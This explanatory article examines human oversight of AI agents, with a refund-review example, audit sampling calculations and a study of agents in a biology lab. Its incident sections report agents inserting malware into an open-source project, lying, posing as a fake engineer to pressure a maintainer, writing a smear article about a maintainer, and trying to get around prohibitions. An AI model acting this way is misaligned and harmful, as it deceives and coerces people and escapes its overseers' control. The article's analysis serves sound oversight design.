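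Licensed professionals have more at stake personally. The law firm argues in its Mondaq commentary that when a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser consistently defers to an agent, "deference becomes abdication", though this is an opinion, not a court ruling. But a clinician who signs a medical-necessity denial under California's law is stating that they made the decision, and an agent's recommendation wouldn't relieve them of the duty to consider the patient's case.

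## What does a person need in order to oversee agents effectively?

To oversee an agent effectively, a person needs the power to change the outcome, knowledge of the relevant facts, enough attention to use both, and the intention to do the job properly. When an agent reads the file for the reviewer, the reviewer usually loses knowledge of the facts before the other three, and may not notice. Researchers have suggested many ways to keep reviewers alert and skilled, but there is little evidence of how well these work for people who supervise agents.

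### Four conditions, applied to the refund

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives these conditions from the purpose of oversight, which it takes to be reducing risk. A person can usually avert a risk only if an available action would avert it, they know about both the risk and the action, they can carry the action out, and they want to.

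Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees software that assesses university applications may only need permission to disregard its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues call a control that changes nothing, such as a broken stop button, a "pseudo-option". The shop's employee has causal power if overruling the model gets the customer a refund. If the shop ignores what the employee enters, overruling the model is only a pseudo-option. The employee keeps this power when an agent only reads the file, but if the agent also clicks the buttons while the employee is at lunch, the employee can only reverse the refusal afterwards.

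When an agent reads the file and gives the employee a verdict without the evidence, the employee loses epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and choose the right response. The employee needs to know when the parcel arrived, and can't learn that from the answer "agree". They also can't learn from it that the model sometimes counts from the scheduled delivery date, which they would need to know to decide which files deserve a closer look. If the agent showed them the carrier's scan instead, they might know more than after a hurried reading of the file.

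Self-control means being able to choose any available action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, as can work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Acting quickly doesn't remove it by itself, since Sterz and colleagues count a worker who hits the stop button by reflex as self-controlled. An employee who approves a refusal within seconds may therefore still have self-control, but one who has clicked "approve" thirty-nine times with almost nothing to read in between may have stopped making decisions.

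The employee must also intend to prevent wrong refusals, while giving proper weight to the shop's other interests. Sterz and colleagues warn about conflicts between roles, such as a hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also watch for unfairness in the ranking. A bonus for clearing the queue would put the employee in a similar position. Holding reviewers accountable can make them more attentive, but it can also backfire. If the employee has to write a report only when they overrule the model, they may let a refusal stand even when they doubt it.

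*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers can't stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an employee who never learned of the scan isn't fully responsible for the refusal, though they may be responsible for choosing not to open the file. Legal responsibility can follow different rules. Power and knowledge also seem to be linked in people's experience. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one, though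 this doesn't show that they would catch fewer errors.

The four conditions are a definition supported by argument. The definition depends heavily on the word "sufficient", but Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees and leave open how much is enough. An organisation can use the conditions to work out why its review fails, but it needs to test the review on cases with known errors to find out how often it fails.

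### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe what oversight of agents involves in practice. For the research institute Data & Society, they observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory tasks.

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into knowing what the system can and can't do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. Knowledge and observation correspond roughly to epistemic access, and control and intervention to causal power. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. But a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, and in the systems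 Passi and Singh observed, developers put most effort into intervention and sometimes control.

In Passi and Singh's terms, people can oversee an agent by auditing its work after it finishes, monitoring it while it works or steering it before it starts.

The need for auditing is illustrated by a task in which an agent compared how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted range, and at first the scientists thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had represented the whole group with data from one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed.

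The same thing could happen in the shop. If a parcel arrives on its scheduled day, a model that counts from the scheduled date will reach the right answer by the wrong method. A reviewer who checks only results would conclude that the model handles dates correctly, and would see the error only when a parcel arrived late.

Auditing agents' steps takes far longer than checking their result. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, a log of 7,230 words, to answer a question about which US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is no substitute for an audit, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

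The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, monitored an agent's work with a simple plot. The agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The plot showed the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, the analysis has already gone wrong. Ryo could check this at a glance, without reading the agent's code.

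But the plot couldn't reveal every error. One programming language used at the laboratory numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks normal. The episode is good evidence of what a useful warning sign looks like. However, the team examined its agents' output and logs after each run instead of watching them continuously, so the episode is only weak evidence that a person can keep up with an agent as it works. Passi and Singh regard live monitoring as exceptionally difficult.

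Steering led to an argument about how much to tell an agent in advance. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so the agent would get credit for a method the scientists had supplied. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

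The shop doesn't have to worry about giving its agent too much help, but it can't easily know in advance what help the agent will need. An instruction to count from the carrier's delivery date would have kept the agent from wrongly refusing the coat, but someone would have had to foresee the mistake to write it. A manager who tried to foresee every mistake would soon be doing most of the agent's work.

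Specialists whose job was to examine agents made these observations, which don't show how often ordinary users would find such errors. An employee with forty refusals to review has much less time for each. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to provide time and training for oversight, and to specify who may stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or require it to repeat the work. Otherwise the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

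### Why supervisors lose their skills

A reviewer with enough time and authority also needs to know how to do the work. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument of *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, as follows: the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. The system handles the routine cases on which they would have practised, so they are least prepared for the rare and difficult cases in which they have to take over.

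An employee who decided refunds by hand would have dealt with many late parcels and learned where to find the carrier's scans. After a year of approving the model's refusals, they may no longer think to look for the scans. A new employee who has only approved refusals may never have learned where to find them.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, which can make supervision harder than earlier automation did. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the agent's plans, tools and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can properly review them. Studies of prolonged AI use report weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. Research has also found that experienced developers who oversee coding agents assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

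Much of the evidence that people lose skills comes from other uses of AI, and some of it is self-reported. One early result was lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from reviewing refunds. The evidence makes a loss of oversight skills plausible, but doesn't establish how many more errors people let through after months of supervising agents. The decline that Anthropic measured within single sessions is a separate problem, because rest can relieve fatigue but doesn't restore a lost skill.

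Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that careless approvals could make later agents harder to oversee. A tired reviewer might quickly approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer then trains on that approval as a success, the training favours confident summaries and simplified plans. Reviewers find these easier to skim, so they approve the next plan with even less thought. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer rewards approval as a stand-in for correct action.

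Some evidence supports the separate steps of the loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and research has found that users prefer models that agree with them. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't demonstrate it in a working product. They propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue.

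Secret delegation could make the problem worse. If the employee passes on a chatbot's "agree" and a supplier trains its model on the shop's approvals, the supplier would mistake the chatbot's answer for a person's judgement.

### Do the remedies work?

Sterz et al. and Mitchell et al. both suggest that reviewers reach their own decision before seeing the AI's. In the shop, the employee would read the file and enter "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the model's decision. This prevents the model's answer from influencing their first judgement and leaves a record that an auditor can compare with the final decision.

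In the ICLR 2025 trial, reviewers who had already given a score were still willing to revise their reviews when an AI suggested changes, but the trial didn't measure how many errors they caught. Deciding before consulting the AI also gives up much of the time that automation saves. Reading forty refusals at three minutes each would take two hours, and at a 5 per cent error rate only two would be wrong.

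A forced pause is less demanding. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for some time before their final decision partly countered anchoring, but also made them less willing to accept the system. They don't give the size of either effect. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A shop's employees might therefore ask to have the pause removed, or spend it looking at something else.

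An explanation can help a reviewer only if it is correct and the reviewer examines it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people rarely engage with every detail, and an explanation can anchor their judgment or create unjustified trust. The two-line summary in the refund example is a clear explanation, but it counts from the wrong date.

Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that deliberately exposing people to a system's errors in training can make them better at finding such errors later. But they also report that studies have found inconsistent benefits from training and from displaying how confident a system is.

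Another approach is to ask people about fewer cases. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. The system decides alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, people who could choose only from the set made more accurate decisions with the system. But a set with a 95 per cent guarantee can omit the right answer in 5 per cent of cases. If the model confidently used the wrong delivery date, a person might never review the decision about the coat.

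People don't necessarily review more carefully when they have fewer cases, either. In Yan's experiment, people blocked no more of the overreach when an AI filter cut the number of actions they reviewed.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. For example, the shop could have the employee decide five of the forty refunds each morning from the original files alone. These measures are sensible responses to fatigue and lost practice, and a scheduled break doesn't depend on a tired employee realising that they need it. However, Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how much the measures help people who supervise agents.

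An organisation could also watch for signs that review is becoming careless, such as shorter review times with an unchanged approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge employees' performance. The monitoring would also become less informative once employees knew about it, because they could leave files open without reading them. Employees would find it harder to fake reading if the organisation tested them with planted errors.

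Changing the reviewer's job may matter as much as changing the review interface. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to avoid assigning review to people who benefit from an approval, and to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. If the shop counts only how many files the employee clears, time spent checking the carrier's scan makes the employee look less productive.

### Will people adapt, or will better tools be enough?

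Some critics expect the problem to fade because people may learn how to supervise agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as the work proceeds. They also say that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people.

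People may still adapt, even though the difference identified in the reply is real. Passi and Singh expect users who repeatedly deal with partly completed tasks to get better at recognizing where agents fail, and Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators found errors in automated systems. But people need feedback to adapt. A developer learns from a program that crashes, while the shop's employee may never hear about a customer who was wrongly refused and gave up.

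Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better tools, such as explanations and logs, would solve the problem. Some of their own proposals are tools, including a way to group related changes so that a person can review them together. But they argue that people still need critical judgement to use an explanation, that prolonged AI use may weaken this judgement, and that no interface can fix a badly staffed review team.

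This position is reasonable for the refund, because a screen that showed the scheduled and actual delivery dates side by side would make the error much easier to see, even for a tired employee. The screen wouldn't help an employee who lacked the authority to pay the refund, or one who had handed the whole queue to an agent.

### The student and the invented engineer

An incident in July 2026 shows what an informed reviewer can achieve under pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those of public products. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's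 Mythos 5 model took 17 of those actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, which Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* identifies as the network scanner myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, noticed the proposed change and warned on the project's page that it contained hidden malware.

The agent replied from the account that had submitted the code, claiming that the change was harmless. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree with the first and press the project's maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He checked his suspicion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by it. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

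The maintainer had the power to refuse, and Demir's warning revealed a fact that the agent was trying to hide. AISI also reports that a member of the public, apparently Demir, opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, so he didn't have to rely on anyone's description of it. He used an AI to check his judgement, but he also had his own evidence. An employee who sees only the agent's "agree" has no such evidence to help them resist a confident answer.

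AISI says that a human maintainer caught the code, but according to Reuters a bystander, Demir, raised the alarm first. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, and it isn't clear how much credit the maintainer deserves. Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and found the code while looking for projects to improve his portfolio. If he had chosen another project, the maintainer would have seen two accounts vouching for the code and perhaps nobody warning against it.

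AISI concedes that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Its staff discovered the activity only after a general security alert about unusual data transfers, because AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. It has since begun to introduce monitoring that can block such actions. We also can't infer from one rejected attack how often maintainers would approve similar code.

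Reading an agent's reasoning might not have exposed the danger either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A supervisor who believed its reasoning could have mistaken a real attack for part of the test.

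Other maintainers have faced pressure after saying no. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes rejecting an agent's contribution to matplotlib, a widely used graphing tool. The agent then published an article that attacked his character and accused him of prejudice. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand the change. The shop could similarly require its employee to enter the actual delivery date, and the document that proves it, before upholding a refusal.

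## How should review be divided between agents and people?

No single way of dividing review between agents and people finds every kind of error. The most defensible arrangement is to have people decide the few cases that are serious or hard to undo, an AI reviewer check the rest, and a person audit a random sample of the AI reviewer's approvals. Arithmetic and published guidance support this arrangement more than experiments do.

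### Four places for a person

A person can review every action, review only the cases an AI reviewer escalates, approve the agent's plans and rules in advance, or audit a random sample of finished decisions. The table compares these four options for 10,000 refund decisions, assuming one person can carefully review 120 a day (six hours' work at three minutes each).

| What the person does | Errors they can find | Errors they can't find | Time needed |
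|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every action | Any error visible in the file, before it takes effect | Patterns across many cases, and whatever a tired reviewer overlooks | 83 person-days |
| Reviews only escalations | Right decisions that the AI reviewer stopped | Wrong decisions that the AI reviewer approved | 4 person-days for 490 escalations |
| Approves plans and rules in advance | A bad rule, before it affects anyone | Mistakes in applying a good rule, and situations nobody foresaw | About the same for any number of decisions |
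| Audits a random sample | Wrong approvals, if they are common enough to turn up | Rare errors, and errors outside the sample | 5 person-days for 598 decisions |

A person who reviews every decision has to stay careful for all 83 days. Even the careful employee in the earlier example overturned only 80 per cent of the wrong refusals, and at that rate 100 of 500 wrong decisions would stand. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Someone who judges one file at a time can also miss fraud that is visible only across files, such as twenty small refunds to the same bank account.

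Software can enforce rules approved in advance on every action, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes that people specify which tools and data each agent may use, how much it may spend and how many other agents it may start. Software would then allow each action, block it, remove the unsafe part or pass it to a person. The paper acknowledges that an agent can stay within these limits and still do its task badly. For example, the shop's model had permission to refuse refunds, so rules of this kind would not have stopped it from refusing one for the coat.

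### Why escalation never reveals wrong approvals

Suppose the AI reviewer escalates 490 of the shop's 10,000 decisions. An employee examines them and finds that 300 were wrong and 190 were right. The employee has learned that about three in five escalations were justified, but nothing about the 9,510 decisions that the AI reviewer approved. All of these situations would produce the same 490 escalations:

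| Wrong decisions by the first model | Escalated | Wrongly approved | AI reviewer's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 | 90% |

The employee sees only the wrong decisions that the AI reviewer caught, so studying the 490 files more carefully can't show how many it missed.

The employee's corrections can even make the AI reviewer worse. In all 190 mistakes the employee finds, the AI reviewer was too strict, so a developer who tunes it on those corrections will make it more lenient. It will then escalate fewer cases, and a manager who sees a shorter queue may think the system has improved.

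An organisation can test escalation by giving the reviewing agent cases that ought to reach a person. April Chin, who runs the AI assurance firm Resaro, calls for tests of this handover in Computer Weekly's *Building security and trust in AI agents* (2025). Such tests are necessary because a reviewing agent may not escalate at all, as happened with the two small models in Ali's experiment.

### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

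An organisation can also decide in advance which cases go to a person, rather than rely on the AI reviewer to pass on cases it is unsure about. AWS recommends sorting an agent's actions into tiers by risk. Agents may read data without approval, while a low-risk change needs approval from one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people or through a separate channel. AWS also recommends taking circumstances into account when sorting, such as the time of day and how often the agent has made similar requests.

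AWS says that fixed rules should sort requests into review tiers, rather than a language model that reads the same untrusted material the request is based on. Otherwise, text planted in a customer's file could cause the model to classify a large refund as routine. A language model may suggest a tier, but ordinary software has to recheck it.

The obvious rule for refunds is a maximum amount. In Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*, Neha Rungta of AWS asks whether a company would let a support agent refund $100 or $200 by itself. Royal Hansen of Google compares such limits to those on a credit card, which can cap the number of transactions as well as their value. The shop needs both limits, since an agent limited to $200 per refund could still make fifty refunds of $190.

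A limit on payments would not protect the customer with the coat. Refusing a refund moves no money and deletes no data, so software that sorts actions by their technical effect might put it in the lowest tier. The shop has to list refusals as decisions and rank them by how much the customer could lose. It also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. AWS's usual default is to block the action, which is sensible for a payment. For a refusal, the equivalent is to keep it from becoming final, because otherwise the customer loses money whenever the employee is too busy to answer.

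Reversibility depends on the organisation as well as the action. The shop can reverse a wrong refusal for weeks, but only if someone notices it. It must also be able to stop an agent that keeps making the same mistake. In early results from a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, 56 per cent of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*).

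A person can approve some routine actions once for all future cases. AWS accepts this if the approval covers only a specific command, resource or set of values, and if the organisation can inspect and revoke it. High-risk actions should require fresh approval each time or at set intervals. If a person approves every future action of some type without further limits, they no longer review any decisions of that type.

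The tiers can change as evidence accumulates. According to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, an organisation should record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the three agree for long enough, people can review the agent's actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand, and eventually the agent can do that type of task alone. The organisation should restore human approval if results get worse, and keep permanent limits where the possible harm is too great.

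This plan is weak if the organisation looks mainly at the first two items. An employee who approves everything will agree with the agent perfectly, and so will one who pastes each file into a chatbot and copies its answer. The organisation would then give the agent more freedom because nobody had checked its decisions. Only the third item, what actually happened, can prevent this. For a refund, that means finding out when the parcel arrived.

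### Which part of a case should a person check?

A person may not need to examine a whole file. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied how to choose the parts of a case on which human judgement adds most. An AI first rates every part, and a person then judges only a few. In a simplified version of their method, the value of asking a person about one part is

β² × V.

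V is the variation in people's judgements that the AI's ratings can't predict, and β is how strongly that variation affects the final outcome. A question is worth asking a person only if both are large. In the shop, an employee gains little by recalculating the days between two dates, because the model already does this reliably. The model may find it hard to judge whether the customer wrote politely, but politeness shouldn't affect the refund. It is more useful to ask the employee when the parcel actually arrived, because that date affects the outcome and the model sometimes gets it wrong.

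Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR in 2019 and 2021. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence, and tried to predict the average score that human reviewers gave the paper. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly for a verdict, it recommended accepting 2,166 of 2,246 rejected papers. A statistical model that used only GPT-5-mini's ratings of the ten aspects was off by about 0.70 points on average. The error was 0.481 points with human judgements on all ten aspects, and 0.475 with the AI's ratings plus human judgements on three aspects. For the other two language models, adding human judgements on three aspects brought the error within 0.013 points of the result with human judgements on all ten.

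The three aspects were evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of the right questions did as well as the formula. Asking about the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers were likely to disagree most did worse, by 0.08 to 0.14 points when the budget was two aspects. A large but constant disagreement can be harmless, because an AI that always scores half a point too high is easy to correct.

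These results are probably optimistic. The study used a language model to extract the "human judgements" from old reviews instead of asking reviewers new questions, and it used the same reviewers' scores as the target. But when the judgements came from one reviewer and the target from the others, three aspects still recovered 89 to 95 per cent of the improvement available from using all ten. The study also measured how well a few answers predict the usual verdict, not whether that verdict was right. Tan and colleagues make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer may have to read the whole paper to answer three questions about it.

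The method can also miss subjects that are important but seldom come up. Fewer than 4 per cent of the reviews mentioned ethics, so the formula never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations choose some subjects that a person must always judge, whatever the formula selects. Including ethics added one question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy. The shop could likewise have a person judge any complaint that a product had injured someone.

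### How many approvals should a person audit?

Tan and colleagues also recommend that people fully review a random share of cases to find AI errors in the parts that nobody would otherwise check. A short calculation gives the number of cases needed.

Let q be the share of the AI reviewer's approvals that are wrong. One approval chosen at random is right with probability 1 − q, so n of them are all right with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The shop wants this probability to be small, because an audit that finds only right decisions would give a false impression. If it wants to find at least one wrong approval with confidence c, it needs

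n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q),

rounded up to a whole number. For 95 per cent confidence this is roughly 3 divided by q.

| Rate of wrong approvals to detect | Cases for 95% confidence | Time at 120 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 person-days |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5 person-days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 person-days |

The required sample size barely depends on how many decisions the shop makes, so an audit of 598 cases is just as informative for a million refunds as for 10,000. (For small batches, the formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary.) Rare errors take many reviews to find, though, and an audit that finds no errors doesn't prove there are none. If the shop audits 598 of 9,510 approvals and all of them are right, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.5 per cent of approvals are wrong, but this could still mean wrong decisions for 47 customers.

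The formula assumes that every approval has the same chance of selection, so the sample can't be the first 598 of the month or the cases that customers complained about. Even a random sample can contain too few cases of the kind that matters. If a tenth of the decisions are refusals, the sample will include about 60 of them, which is only enough to detect an error rate of about 5 per cent or higher. A shop that worries mainly about wrong refusals should sample refusals separately.

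The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If they recognise only half, the shop needs 1,197 cases instead of 598, because detectable errors are half as common. If they recognise 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, it needs about 4,400. The auditor should therefore look up the delivery in the carrier's own system, without asking an agent for the answer, and reach a decision before seeing the AI's.

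An audit is also weak evidence about decisions made after the supplier updates the model. AWS describes a design for processing claims in which software scores decisions against known correct answers and can detect a decline "within days". That is plausible where correct answers arrive quickly. If a person has to establish them, at a rate of 120 a day, detecting even a rise in the error rate to 0.5 per cent takes a week's work.

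### Planted test cases

An audit has to examine many correct decisions to find a few wrong ones. An organisation can avoid this by planting test cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used this method.

The same planted cases can test an AI reviewer and a human one. The shop can run the whole set on the AI before deployment and again after each update, at little cost. It can test the employee by putting a few unmarked cases into the ordinary queue each week, but it must make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real customer. The set should also include correct decisions that look suspicious, to measure how often each reviewer wrongly blocks them.

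Planted cases can give a misleading miss rate if they don't resemble real errors. Suppose the shop plants 100 wrong refusals and the AI reviewer misses 10. If it also misses 10 per cent of real errors, the 300 real errors it caught are nine-tenths of the total, and only about 33 got through. But suppose an audit of 598 approvals then finds 13 wrong ones. That suggests about 200 wrong approvals among all 9,510, a miss rate of 40 per cent. The planted errors were probably too easy. A manager inventing wrong refusals will naturally think of bad arithmetic, which a language model spots at once, and not of a scan missing from the file.

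The shop can make its planted cases more realistic by copying errors that audits and complaints have revealed, in roughly the same proportions. The planted cases will still cover only the kinds of error the shop already knows about, so they can't replace the audit. Planting too many also makes the test less realistic, because an employee whose queue is one-fifth planted errors will learn to expect errors and read more carefully than usual. An AI reviewer may likewise behave differently if invented names or dates make a case look like a test.

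### Proving that a person judged

For decisions that remain with people, the organisation needs a record that distinguishes a person's review from an agent's. A useful record combines who approved the decision, what they saw, how long they took, why they decided as they did, and which AI they used.

First, a name in a log doesn't prove who approved an action. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, an opinion article by a product manager at Yubico, argues that companies must be able to prove cryptographically that a specific, authorised person approved a high-stakes action. The person might have to touch a hardware key or give a fingerprint, which would stop an agent from approving actions while that person is away. The person could still approve actions without reading them.

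The organisation has to keep a copy of what the person saw in order to show it later. AWS recommends storing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the relevant data and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer, and showing them where the reviewer approves or rejects the action. An investigator can then check whether the carrier's scan was on the screen. AWS also recommends logging the times of the notification and the response. The time between them can overstate how long the reviewer spent reading, because the request may have waited in a queue, so the log should also show when the reviewer opened each document.

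The reasons should mention a fact the reviewer had to look for, such as the date on the carrier's scan. But an agent could have found the scan, so the record should also state whether the reviewer used an AI, what it answered, and whether the reviewer had formed a view before asking it. Reviewers needn't be embarrassed to say they used an agent to find the scan, but if the shop punishes every use of AI, they will leave this part of the record blank.

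An honest record shows when an approval didn't come from a person. *Agent-Native Applications* reports tests in which a script approved every request at the "human" checkpoints so that the runs could finish. The log recorded this, so a reader wouldn't mistake the script for a person.

### When one operator controls both agents

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. Two agents can appear to satisfy the rule while one person controls both. An employee might run one agent that issues refunds and another that approves them. The log would show two identities, but the employee could instruct both agents to favour a friend, or give both the same mistaken rule about delivery dates. Using models from different companies would reduce shared errors, but the same person would still control both agents.

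Limiting each agent's permissions doesn't fully prevent people from using agents to approve their own work. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, writes in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it. Suppose an employee may issue refunds and approve colleagues' refunds, but not approve their own. The employee could have one agent issue a refund and another approve it, and neither agent would exceed the employee's permissions. The software must therefore check who operates each agent and reject the approval if the same person operates both.

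Somebody else should also control the reviewing agent's instructions. In *Agent-Native Applications*, the agent that coordinates the others may propose changes, but separate software checks them against the approved limits, and changing those limits requires independent authorisation. The logs need the same protection. AWS says agents should not be able to edit their own audit logs, just as no organisation would let employees edit theirs. Someone outside the refunds team should draw the audit sample, and only after the decisions are final, so that nobody can give the sampled cases special care.

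In a small shop, one manager may run everything. The owner or an outside accountant could still draw the sample and check it. This is weaker than having different people control the two agents, because it finds misuse only afterwards, but it brings in a second person.

### Should people still approve individual cases?

Some security specialists want to move away from case-by-case human approval. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares reviewers with hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually miss a real emergency. He says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions quickly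 lose discipline in the same way.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which the person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the particular action. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log distinguishes an agent acting on someone's behalf from that person acting directly. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Brandwine concedes that agents sometimes try to get around a prohibition. For example, an agent that lacks permission to upgrade a database by deleting and recreating it may try another way to get the same result.

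Others insist that a named person approve consequential decisions. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, says that only an authenticated human should approve an irreversible or high-consequence action, using a trusted device and a fingerprint. He rejects approval by another agent because an attacker who had taken over an agent could authorise the transaction that the approval was meant to stop. The Yubico manager takes a similar view. Both work for companies that sell authentication products, and Amazon sells the infrastructure on which agents run, so both sides have a commercial interest in the question.

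The two positions are closer than they sound. Brandwine objects to repeated approval, but AWS still wants a person to make the final decision when an agent could change valuable production data, start a financial transaction or send sensitive information externally. Surace would let agents carry out routine work alone. The Next Web presents Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing with Amazon, but the Google executive it quotes was talking about defence against cyberattacks, and IBM argued that people should be accountable at every stage.

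They still disagree about what human approval is for. Surace wants it to block an attacker, which it can do even if the person reads quickly, as long as an agent can't imitate the fingerprint. Brandwine wants responsibility to rest with someone who can change how the agent works. In the shop, that person is the manager who deployed the model and can correct its rule on delivery dates, rather than the employee who approves forty refusals. IBM warns that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", where the approval mainly shifts blame. But holding the manager responsible afterwards doesn't bring back a deleted database, so accountability can't replace prior approval for irreversible actions.

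Amazon's own practice has varied. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that, after a series of outages, junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. The rule puts a qualified person in charge, but it selects changes by who made them and how, rather than by how much damage they could do. If most code involves AI, senior engineers could soon face the flood of routine approvals that Brandwine describes.

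### Ten thousand refunds

Suppose the shop combines the four divisions for its 10,000 decisions. The manager approves a rule that the 30 days run from the carrier's delivery date, and ordinary software looks up that date. The agent may pay up to $200 by itself, with a daily limit on the total. An AI reviewer checks every decision and escalates 490 to the employee. Another 210 are payments above $200, which go to the employee even if the AI reviewer approved them. The employee decides 700 cases in total, which takes just under six days.

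The other 9,300 decisions take effect without a person reviewing them first. Someone outside the refunds team draws 598 of them at random, and an auditor spends five days checking that sample. Human review takes about 11 person-days in total, compared with 83 for reviewing everything. If the law entitles some of these customers to a human decision, the shop has to move their cases to the employee's queue as well, because an audit wouldn't meet that duty.

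If 196 of the 9,300 decisions are wrong, the audit would find about 13 of them. The shop can estimate from 13 errors in 598 cases that roughly 110 to 340 of the 9,300 are wrong. It should then look for a common cause. Perhaps nine of the 13 orders arrived in two parcels and the software fetched the date of the wrong one, which the manager hadn't foreseen. The shop can have software list every order with two deliveries, reopen those decisions, correct the rule and add a few such orders to its planted cases.

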